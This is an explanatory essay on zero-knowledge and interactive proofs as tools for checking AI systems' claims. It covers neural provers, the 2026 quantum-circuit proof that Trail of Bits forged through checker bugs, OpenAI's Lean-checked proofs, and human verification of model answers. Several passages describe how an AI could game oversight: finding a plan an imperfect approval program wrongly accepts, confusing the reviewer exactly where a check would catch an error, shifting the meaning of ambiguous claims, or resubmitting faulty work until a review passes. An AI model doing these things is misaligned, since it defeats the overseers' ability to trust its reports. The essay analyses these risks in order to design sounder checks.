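If someone built this tool into the robust protocols, an overseer would probably learn little beyond the verdict and her sample of questions. This is a conjecture, because other parts of the protocols would need the same treatment. For example, when later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover also sends checksums computed from its whole list, and these could reveal information about entries outside the sample.

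The second situation is harder. Suppose an AI system must prove that it has a treatment plan a certain specialist would approve, without showing anyone the plan. The verifier can't tell whether the specialist would approve the plan unless she sees it, and then it is no longer secret. Aaronson and Wigderson use the same reasoning to show that the 1986 theorem does not relativize. They prove that an oracle exists for which secure encryption is possible but some claims with short witnesses have no zero-knowledge proof.

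In *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?*, Rosulek proved a stronger result about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the prover and the verifier can run such a function but cannot see its code, the prover has no general way to show that a number y is one of the function's outputs while hiding the input x that produces it. This holds even if the verifier follows the rules and a trusted party helps with the setup.

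Liang and Pandey summarise the proof in *Towards a Unified Approach to Black-Box Constructions of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. It starts with a function that gives a different output for every input, and secretly changes the output at x from y to something else, so that no input gives y. The verifier could notice the change only by trying x himself, which he almost never does if the protocol hides x. He therefore still accepts the claim that y is an output, although it is now false.

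These theorems concern abstract functions, and how far they apply to a given specialist depends on how unpredictable she is. Rosulek points out that the obstacle disappears for functions whose code one can work out by querying them enough times. If a program could predict the specialist perfectly, the verifier could run it in her place, and the standard construction would hide the whole plan.

If the program is imperfect, the proof would establish only that the program approves the plan. An AI system could then search for a plan that the program wrongly approves, and the specialist would never see that plan.

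Low-degree oracles allow both secrecy and efficient checking. Aaronson and Wigderson show this with a protocol that lets a verifier confirm the oracle's answer to a question Y that the prover keeps secret.

The prover draws a random line through Y and computes the oracle's answers along it, which form a polynomial in one variable. She commits to the line and the polynomial. The verifier chooses a number, which the prover combines with a secret number of her own to fix a place on the line. She reveals the point at that place, and he asks the oracle about it. The point is equally likely to be any point other than Y, so he learns nothing about Y from it. Finally, she proves in zero knowledge that her polynomial gives the oracle's answer at that point and the claimed answer at Y. If she lied about the answer at Y, her polynomial would be wrong almost everywhere on the line, and he would probably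 catch her.

The verifier in this protocol learns nothing from the oracle's reply that he couldn't have learned by asking about a random point himself. This method fails with a human judge, because she has to understand the questions she asks.

A human judge therefore limits how much a prover can hide, but she may still see very little. If a task involves a million judgements and the verifier samples 200 of them, the judge sees one in every 5,000. If an organisation sent the 200 questions to 200 different people, the check would be just as sound, but nobody would see more than one step of the reasoning.

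### Training a prover to reveal less

The obstacle with human judges doesn't arise when the verifier is a program. In Hammond and Adam-Day's neural interactive proofs, both prover and verifier are neural networks, and they learn a protocol by playing a game instead of following one that a cryptographer designed.

Training adjusts each network to minimise a number called its loss. In the basic game, the verifier's loss counts its errors on the hardest true claim and the hardest false one. The prover's loss rises when the verifier rejects a true claim and falls when the verifier accepts a false one. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the verifier and prover form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then plays its best reply.

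In the zero-knowledge version, the second verifier and the simulator have losses of their own. For a claim x, write Real(x) for the second verifier's conversation with the prover and Sim(x) for the simulator's imitation. The new losses all depend on the largest gap between them,

$$D=\max_x\ \tfrac12\sum_m\bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{Real}(x)=m]-\Pr[\mathrm{Sim}(x)=m]\bigr|,$$

where m runs over all possible conversations. This is the distance Δ from the definition of zero knowledge, taken at its worst over all claims. The second verifier's loss is −D, so it looks for questions whose answers are hard to imitate. The simulator's loss is D. The prover keeps its old loss and pays an extra penalty of c·D, where the designer chooses c.

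Hammond and Adam-Day also require secrecy when the claim is false, which the standard definition doesn't. To make this possible, they tell the simulator whether the claim is true. In the coloured sheet example, a simulator that knew the sheet was red all over could imitate Alice by writing down random guesses, about half of them wrong.

Their theorem states that if the first verifier commits to a strategy, the prover commits next, and all the players reach an approximate equilibrium, the result is a valid interactive proof with the desired secrecy. It assumes that a proof with that much secrecy exists for the problem, and the secrecy must be statistical, meaning that it holds up against unlimited computing power. For claims in general, the 1980s theorems guarantee only computational secrecy, which is weaker. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

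Hammond and Adam-Day tried the method on a puzzle about whether one small graph is a relabelling of another, using a dataset of 10,000 random graphs. In the basic game, verifiers that couldn't solve the puzzle alone learned to do so with the prover's help. In one simple strategy they describe that works here, the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. Each truthful reply reveals part of the relabelling, which is the witness.

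In the zero-knowledge game, the prover leaked less as the penalty c rose, though the trend was rough. The experiment measured the average gap between real and imitated conversations, while the theorem concerns the worst case over all claims. The experiment also tested the prover against only one trained opponent, and a better opponent might have extracted more.

Soundness was just as approximate in a harder test with language models. Verifiers based on GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether Python programs met their specifications, with help from provers based on the stronger GPT-4o. The best protocols improved the verifiers' accuracy by about 11%, which is useful, but error rates stayed far above the one in a million of the classical protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating such methods as a guarantee of safety.

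One reason given for training a prover this way is the fear that a model will be copied. The same fear could arise in oversight when the overseer is an outsider. For instance, a company might have to prove something about its model's work to an auditor who also advises a competitor.

### Models that prove their own answers

If the prover and verifier both learn, the quality of the check depends on how well the verifier was trained. Self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. According to Chen and colleagues, such a model gives an answer and then proves it correct through an interactive proof. The method covers problems that already have such proofs, so it doesn't extend to a specialist's judgement.

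Suppose a model is asked for the largest number that divides both 212 and 159. It answers 53 and adds the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

The model and the verifier have to meet different standards. Soundness must hold for every input and every prover, and it depends only on the verifier, so it holds even if the model's training goes wrong. The completeness requirement is weaker than usual, because the model only has to succeed on most inputs of the kind it will meet in use. On the others, it may fail to prove a correct answer, and the user then has to do without that answer.

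The equation shows why 53 is correct but not how the model found it. The model might have used Euclid's method or remembered a similar problem from its training, and the verifier would accept the answer either way. If the fixed verifier instead ran a zero-knowledge protocol, the model could learn to prove its answer without revealing the equation.

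## Two cases from 2026: a hidden method and machine-checked mathematics

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to back up a discovery that it did not want to publish, so readers could check the claim without seeing the reasons behind it. In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical proofs, many with a version that a computer could check. Almost nobody could follow the proofs, even though the reasoning was public.

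### A circuit that Google kept to itself

Most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which does arithmetic with points on a curve. Adding any two points gives a third. A user picks a secret number k, adds a standard point to itself k times and publishes the result. Ordinary computers cannot recover k from the published point in any reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could, although nobody has yet built one large enough.

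How soon the attack becomes practical depends partly on its circuit, the fixed list of operations the quantum computer would carry out. Researchers usually measure a circuit by its number of qubits, which are the machine's units of memory, and its number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.

On 30 March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two quantum circuits for breaking a key in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Earlier designs needed either about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits, or about as few qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

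The team at Google Quantum AI had always published such circuits in full. This time they feared that a detailed design would help whoever first builds a large quantum computer. But they also wanted people to know what resources the circuits require, because anyone who overestimates them may put off replacing their cryptography. An unsupported claim could look like an attempt to frighten the owners of cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on public confidence. A zero-knowledge proof let the team support the figures without showing the circuits. Dan Boneh, one of their co-authors, had also helped design zkPi, the system for keeping Lean proofs private. In the company's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to do the same.

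Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 test inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The program stops with an error if the circuit gives a wrong answer or exceeds the stated limits. Other software then produced a zero-knowledge proof that the program had run to the end on a circuit Google held. Google did this for two circuits, one with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and the other with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

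These gate counts are far below the headline figures because each circuit only adds two points, and a full attack needs 28 such additions. Each addition also takes about 3 × 2^16 gates to look up a precomputed point. For the first circuit the total is

$$28\times\left(2{,}700{,}000+3\times 2^{16}\right)\approx 81\text{ million},$$

which is within the announced 90 million.

Google's proof has no live verifier to toss coins as Bob did, so the program computes the test inputs from the circuit itself. Any change to the circuit changes the inputs, which makes it hard to tailor a circuit to easy tests. But a dishonest prover could try one faulty circuit after another in private until one got lucky, so a lucky pass has to be extraordinarily unlikely. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most

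$$(1-0.01)^{9024}\approx 2^{-130},$$

which is too small for any feasible number of attempts to help. The proof doesn't show that the circuit is always right, and it doesn't have to, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong.

Babbush and colleagues point out an irony in their choice of proof system. It relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack the proof describes could also forge the proof.

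Readers could confirm the figures and act on them. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, told the firm's clients to design all new systems to withstand quantum attacks, advice the firm could give without seeing a circuit. Clients who followed a premature warning would waste some engineering effort, but if they ignored a correct one, attackers could extract their keys and the damage would be irreversible.

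Symbolic Software was less happy that readers could not study the design, look for further savings or spot a mistake in how Google had put it together. The proof also covers only the addition of two points, and the paper left readers to work out how errors might build up over 28 additions. Symbolic Software argues that this left cryptographers verifying a claim someone else had chosen instead of auditing the work.

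### An accepted proof of an impossible circuit

Two weeks later, Google's software accepted a proof of a much better circuit, with 1,164 qubits, about 8.3 million total operations and no Toffoli gates. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the company made the proof by exploiting bugs in the program that checked the circuits.

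The program did not check that the secret circuit was well formed, so a specially prepared circuit could perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them and use operations that no quantum computer can carry out. The company's circuit added points correctly on all 9,024 inputs, but it actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates and would not have run on a quantum computer.

The cryptography worked as designed. The proof correctly established that the program had run to the end and reported those figures, but the figures were wrong. Nobody familiar with the subject would believe in a circuit with no Toffoli gates, so this forgery was easy to spot. But a forger could have claimed a believable 2 million, and readers could not have told that proof from one based on a real discovery.

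Google fixed the program and issued new proofs for the same circuits. Its scientific claims stood. Trail of Bits credits Google's openness about everything except the circuits, and found the bugs only because Google had released the checking program with good documentation. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the need for trust. Readers who would otherwise have relied on experts in quantum computing had to rely on a programming language, a compiler and a proof system.

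### Sixty-three days

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher (2026) published complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use slightly more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
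| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs and released his code. His paper also explains what the qubits are used for, which readers could not have learned from Google's proof. The most demanding step in adding two points is multiplying two 256-bit numbers and overwriting one of them with the result. Earlier circuits did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, and had to keep many intermediate numbers in memory.

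Schrottenloher runs the algorithm in two passes. The first pass works on one of the numbers and keeps only a record of its choices, such as when it halved or swapped something. The second pass reads the record and applies the matching operations to another pair of numbers, which produces the product. The record takes at least about 543 qubits and the pair takes 512, so together they account for most of the 1,192 qubits. Someone who understands this much can ask sensible questions about improving the method, such as whether the record could be shorter.

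Craig Gidney, who had found Google's original savings and co-authored its paper, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He wrote that he and his colleagues had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the zero-knowledge proof, they had published a more efficient way to multiply as part of a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read their earlier papers could work out the main idea, as Schrottenloher did.

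Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets not to last, even without a trail of earlier papers. Announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, and quantum computing is a small field where a little publicity can multiply the number of people working on something. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Finally, people can sometimes solve a problem just because they know a solution exists. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

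That last point is consistent with the theory, which does not guarantee that the claim itself stays hidden. Experts learned from Google's claim that 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates were enough, so they knew that trying to match those figures would not be wasted effort. Stating the claim also revealed some facts about the design, although Babbush and colleagues considered these unsurprising.

Schrottenloher also had Google's earlier papers, so it is hard to say how much the proof helped him. For the same reason, his success doesn't show how long a secret would last if no published work hinted at it. Gidney nevertheless concluded that hiding the circuits had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that researchers should simply publish openly, which is the opposite of what his colleagues had urged in March.

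A middle position is to publish a zero-knowledge proof first and the technical details later. Trail of Bits notes that security researchers normally publish the details of a flaw about 30 days after a fix becomes available. During the wait, a proof can show people that a fix is urgent, but it can't give defenders what they would learn from the details. For elliptic curves the wait would be long, because replacing the cryptography will take years.

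Once the designs were open, other people improved them quickly. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to minimise a circuit's qubit count multiplied by its Toffoli gate count. Every accepted circuit went into a shared repository, and later contestants built on those circuits. They began with a circuit of 2,715 qubits and about 4 million gates. By 26 July they had reduced this to 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, a product less than half that of Google's best circuit.

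The comparison makes the contest result look slightly better than it is, because the rules supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. A real attack has to select that point inside the quantum computation. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to do this, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still below both of Google's figures.

The contest also used a program to check every entry. Unlike Google's readers, the contestants could see how each accepted circuit worked, so they built on each other's improvements.

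### Hundreds of proofs in one day

OpenAI withheld much less. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 mathematical problems, with results produced by an internal AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and that the model spent around three hours on each result. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

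Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years translating proofs into Lean, examined the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

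A proof checker catches sign errors that a tired human reader can miss, but it checks only what is in the file. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code covered every paper's main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some of the Lean versions were finished.

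Where the Lean file does contain the main theorem, a reader can be confident of the result without reading the argument. Buzzard had already relied on a much larger proof in this way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how the company's Claude model took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude's proof is about 13 million lines long, while Andrew Wiles's original was 129 pages and took mathematicians months to verify.

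Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof. His own computer ran out of memory, so he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores to run the check himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also looked for cheating by having an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned.

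Like the verifier in an interactive proof, Buzzard could be sure of the result after looking at a tiny part of the work. But Anthropic hid nothing from him. He could have read any of the other 13 million lines but didn't need to. He also already understood why Fermat's theorem is true, because mathematicians had been studying and simplifying Wiles's argument for three decades.

Nobody had that head start with the newest results. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version of the proof has 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

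Three days later, Anthropic proved a conjecture of Leslie Valiant's that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. The conjecture is that a formula called the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than a very similar one, the determinant. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released a proof of the same conjecture later that day, with a slightly weaker bound.

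### Reading what the model wrote

OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, has worked towards proving it for as long as he has known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, written the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) said that practically no human had yet understood any of the new proofs, and quoted messages Moshkovitz had sent him as she tried to read the Unique Games proof.

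She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, even though other known results seemed to show that they couldn't. Many of its citations were irrelevant. She could not find a sensible statement of the completeness and soundness properties of one component of the proof, so she asked Astra, an AI model, which put one together from claims scattered throughout the paper. The central construction was a new kind of code that looked bizarre to her, and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

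Moshkovitz had excellent reason to believe the theorem and probably knew as much about the problem as anyone alive. She had the complete argument in front of her, but not a version that an expert could follow. Her messages describe only one evening's reading of one paper, but other people had similar trouble. In a post on 18 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on another reader's verdict that most, and perhaps all, of the papers were hard to read even for experts.

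Making such a text readable is a large job. A month before the big release, OpenAI had offered to let a mathematician write the article about one of its AI-generated proofs, which was more than 100 pages long. theHigherGeometer (2026) objected that this left the mathematician to digest the proof alone, a huge and thankless task that the company's own staff should do.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make a broader complaint in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their own work. That process depends on scarce human attention. They call the October release industrial pollution because its 722 unreadable papers will use up attention that other work needs, and they insist that posting a result is different from submitting it to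 that process.

Lean weakens part of their argument. Mathematicians read each other's proofs closely partly to find errors, and a computer can now do much of that without using anyone's attention. Lean doesn't help with other things readers do, such as noticing that an idea would also work somewhere else. Some mathematicians also find a Lean check unsatisfying as a reason to believe a theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as an appeal to authority. By his standard, he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

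Aaronson rejects the idea that AI companies should leave open problems alone. When the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians never asked for this work, he replied that a mathematical problem is there for anyone to solve. But he also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 solutions could use them for many other things. He adds that this matters less to anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

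For some mathematicians, understanding is the main product. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He writes that his own best theorem came to him on the morning of his last invited talk, and that the proof seemed obvious to him. He mentioned the result at the bottom of a slide but never wrote the proof down, so his audience had nothing they could check.

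Checking without understanding also predates the recent AI models. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own proofs and challenged others to formalise it. Lean's creator, de Moura, recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof and even simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said afterwards that Lean had helped people find their way through a jungle of an argument. Formalisation can therefore make a proof easier to understand when people do it for that purpose.

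Whether it does so on a large scale may depend on how people go about it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) responds to enthusiasts who want AI to translate the whole subject into Lean as fast as possible. It argues that a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, and that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Programmers have faced a similar problem for decades, since they often have to maintain working code they didn't write. Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that mathematicians might learn from that experience.

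No study seems to have measured how long people take to understand a result after a computer has checked it, so the only evidence is impressions from particular dates. Aaronson remarked that almost nobody understood the proofs, but he wrote that on the first day, when people had had little time to study them. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. A week later, theHigherGeometer passed on predictions that people would eventually read, understand and rewrite the proofs, and that this would take time.

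By 12 November, more than five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically run the tests that Buzzard recommends before relying on AI-generated Lean code. He had no reason to think that the papers would fail them. One test is to compare the statement in the Lean file with the one in the paper, which he says is usually easy for an expert. If even this comparison had not been done systematically, people had presumably made little progress in understanding the papers.

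### Hidden and unread

Google's zero-knowledge proof revealed nothing about the circuits beyond the claim itself. Schrottenloher came to understand the method by reading other papers, in which Google's researchers had explained the main idea, and working out the rest himself. Because Google withheld the circuits, people who could not reinvent them could not understand them.

A mathematician who spends a year on the Unique Games paper may well come to understand it. Because the paper is public, she can search it for a definition, ask an AI model to restate a lemma, or look for a simpler route to the same result. But on the day of OpenAI's release, she was hardly better off than if the company had posted only a zero-knowledge proof that it had a Lean proof of the theorem. In either case, she would have known that the theorem was true but not why.

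The two cases are too different for a useful comparison of their timing. Google hid one method whose main idea was already in print, while OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of problems at once, many of which specialists had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's disclosure was also incomplete, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues. For the rest, readers can see the finished argument but not what the model tried first or why it gave up on a more natural approach, which experts would often ask a human author.

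Better writing can make up for some of this. One researcher asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one, according to theHigherGeometer. But the Lean certificate covers only the formal proof, so anyone who learns the argument from the clearer version still has to judge whether its explanations are right.

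## When the verifier is a person and the claim is in ordinary language

Lean can certify a theorem that nobody understands, because the theorem has an exact statement and a program can check every step. A physician who signs off on an AI tool's diagnoses has no such program. She reads an explanation in English, asks some questions and makes up her mind, without the sound check that the theorems about zero knowledge assume.

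In *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) argued that explanations fail to make large language models transparent, and that users should aim for an interaction they can verify. They proposed that the user challenge the model's claims and judge them by its answers. They call a user who can do this an "Effective Verifier".

Their analysis, as summarised in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), assumed a user who could confirm valid answers and identify errors before getting tired. A false claim survived T rounds with probability at most q^T, where q is its chance of surviving one round. A true claim failed with probability at most p^T, where p is the chance that the user raises another challenge in a given round. Longer conversations therefore made both kinds of error rarer. But real users misread things, and honest models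 sometimes give poor answers to fair questions. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues allowed for both failures and found that longer conversations can then make matters worse.

### Fixing the claim

In the 2026 protocol, the claim must be definitely true or false. It must also stay the same throughout the review, so that a model can't escape an awkward question by changing the claim. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins. The physician could use the protocol for "This patient has measles", but Zhang and colleagues exclude matters of preference, creative work and contested judgements.

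It can be hard to say exactly what even a simple English sentence means. In *Debate update*, their 2020 account of testing debate with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. Barnes and Christiano also switched from asking judges whether claims were true to asking which of two answers was better, because sentences such as "The King of France is bald" have no clear truth value.

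A precise claim may still differ from what the user meant. Suppose an organiser asks a model for a conference schedule that lets all the speakers attend their own sessions. Zhang and colleagues turn a request like this into a list of requirements. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and overlapping sessions may not share a speaker or a room. Back-to-back sessions are allowed. If the conference uses two buildings, a schedule could meet every requirement and still make a speaker late, because her first session ends at 10:30 in one building and her second starts at 10:30 in the other.

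The records could also be out of date, and comparing the schedule with them would not reveal that. As with the forged circuit proof, checking the formal claim perfectly doesn't help if it differs from the claim people care about. To find the problem, someone has to compare the list with what the organiser wanted, which is again a judgement in ordinary language.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. Suppose a faulty schedule has a 5% chance of passing, and the model submits twenty faulty schedules in turn. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

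### What a passed check is worth

Once the claim is fixed, the organiser can test it by drawing a requirement at random, asking the model for the relevant entries and comparing them with the records. How much she learns from a pass depends on two numbers. Let q be an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when she carries out the check correctly. Let c be a lower bound on the chance that she carries it out correctly.

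A false claim fails whenever she works correctly and the check exposes the error. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so

$$\Pr[\text{false claim passes}]\le 1-c(1-q).$$

The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it counts a false claim as passing whenever the verifier makes a mistake. If a check exposes half of all errors and she carries it out correctly nine times in ten, a false claim passes at most 55% of the time.

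c has to hold for every answer the model might give. A model could cite accurate records but present them so confusingly that the verifier makes a mistake just when the check would have exposed an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that an average success rate across many people or tasks does not establish c.

A true claim can fail too, either because she makes a mistake or because the model gives an inadequate answer. Let a be a lower bound on the chance that an honest model answers adequately. If the three numbers stay the same in every round, then over n checks

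$$\Pr[\text{false claim accepted}]\le\bigl(1-c(1-q)\bigr)^n,\qquad \Pr[\text{true claim accepted}]\ge(ac)^n.$$

Both bounds fall as n grows. The organiser needs enough checks to push the first bound below her target for false claims, but not so many that the second falls below her target for true ones.

In one of their examples, each check exposes at least 80% of errors and the model always answers adequately. The reviewer does the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and her reliability drops by a tenth of a percentage point with each further check. She wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. A review of two to eleven checks meets both targets. With only one check, she would accept too many false claims, and with twelve, she would mistakenly reject too many true ones.

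She doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' method, she keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review. To limit false acceptance to 5%, she accepts when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

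This remains true when she bases her next question on the last answer, as long as the bound q allows for that. For example, she could follow her suspicions most of the time and draw a fixed share of her questions at random from the list. The score then includes only the chance that a random draw would have caught something.

### Five checks for a matrix, 332 for a schedule

Zhang and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate the benefit of small checks. A model is given two matrices (grids of numbers), each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and presents a third as their product. The reviewer can multiply the two matrices herself with an arithmetic tool and compare the results. That check is exact, so q is 0. But it is a lot to keep track of, and the example assumes that she does it correctly only 93.8% of the time. Her bound on accepting a wrong product is then 6.2%, above her 5% target.

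Instead she can use a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. She picks a random list of twenty 0s and 1s, multiplies the second matrix by this list, and multiplies the first matrix by the result. Then she multiplies the model's matrix by the same list. If the model's product is right, the two answers match. If it has a wrong entry, flipping the digit that multiplies this entry changes the difference between the two answers, so they can't match both before and after the flip. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error.

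Each of these checks is weaker than the full multiplication but easier to do. The example assumes she gets each one right about 99% of the time and the model answers adequately 99% of the time.

| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

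Her other target is to accept at least 90% of correct products, and five is the only number of random checks that meets both targets. With six, she has less effort to spend on each check and one more chance to make a mistake, so she accepts fewer than 90% of correct products.

The result depends heavily on how difficult the full multiplication is assumed to be. Zhang and colleagues report that if the multiplication were half as demanding, the single check would accept at most 3.4% of wrong products and at least 96.6% of correct ones, which would also meet both targets. Nobody measured how demanding either task is for a person, so the example shows only that splitting up a check can help.

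Splitting up the conference schedule doesn't help. A schedule of ten sessions gives 100 requirements: one for the availability of each session's speakers and room, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule breaks just one requirement, a random draw finds it once in 100 times. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. A faulty schedule then passes a check with probability up to

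$$1-0.9\times\tfrac{1}{100}=0.991.$$

She has time for 20 checks, and a faulty schedule could pass all of them 83% of the time. She would need 332 checks to bring this down to 5%. If she chose only one question in five at random and let the conversation guide the rest, she would need 1,663 questions. More time would not solve the problem, because her chance of carrying out all 332 checks correctly may be less than one in a thousand trillion. The formula would then give almost no assurance that she would accept a good schedule.

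She would do better to go through the 100 requirements once. If she made no mistakes, this would settle the question.

The two examples differ because matrix multiplication spreads the effect of an error. One wrong entry makes half of all random tests fail, whereas the organiser finds a double-booked speaker only by comparing the two conflicting sessions. Arguments in ordinary language are usually more like the schedule. A diagnosis can rest on 30 sound observations and one misread scan, and asking about the 30 observations would not reveal the mistake.

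People may also be unreliable when they judge one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Two language models in place of the person

Zhang and colleagues used dialogues between two language models, with no human participants. Most of the dialogues came from the runs in *Trust but Verify*. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The other accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the second model accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones.

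The researchers used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection written for experts. The table covers cases where the second model accepted the first model's original answer.

| Questions | Answering model / checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
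| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

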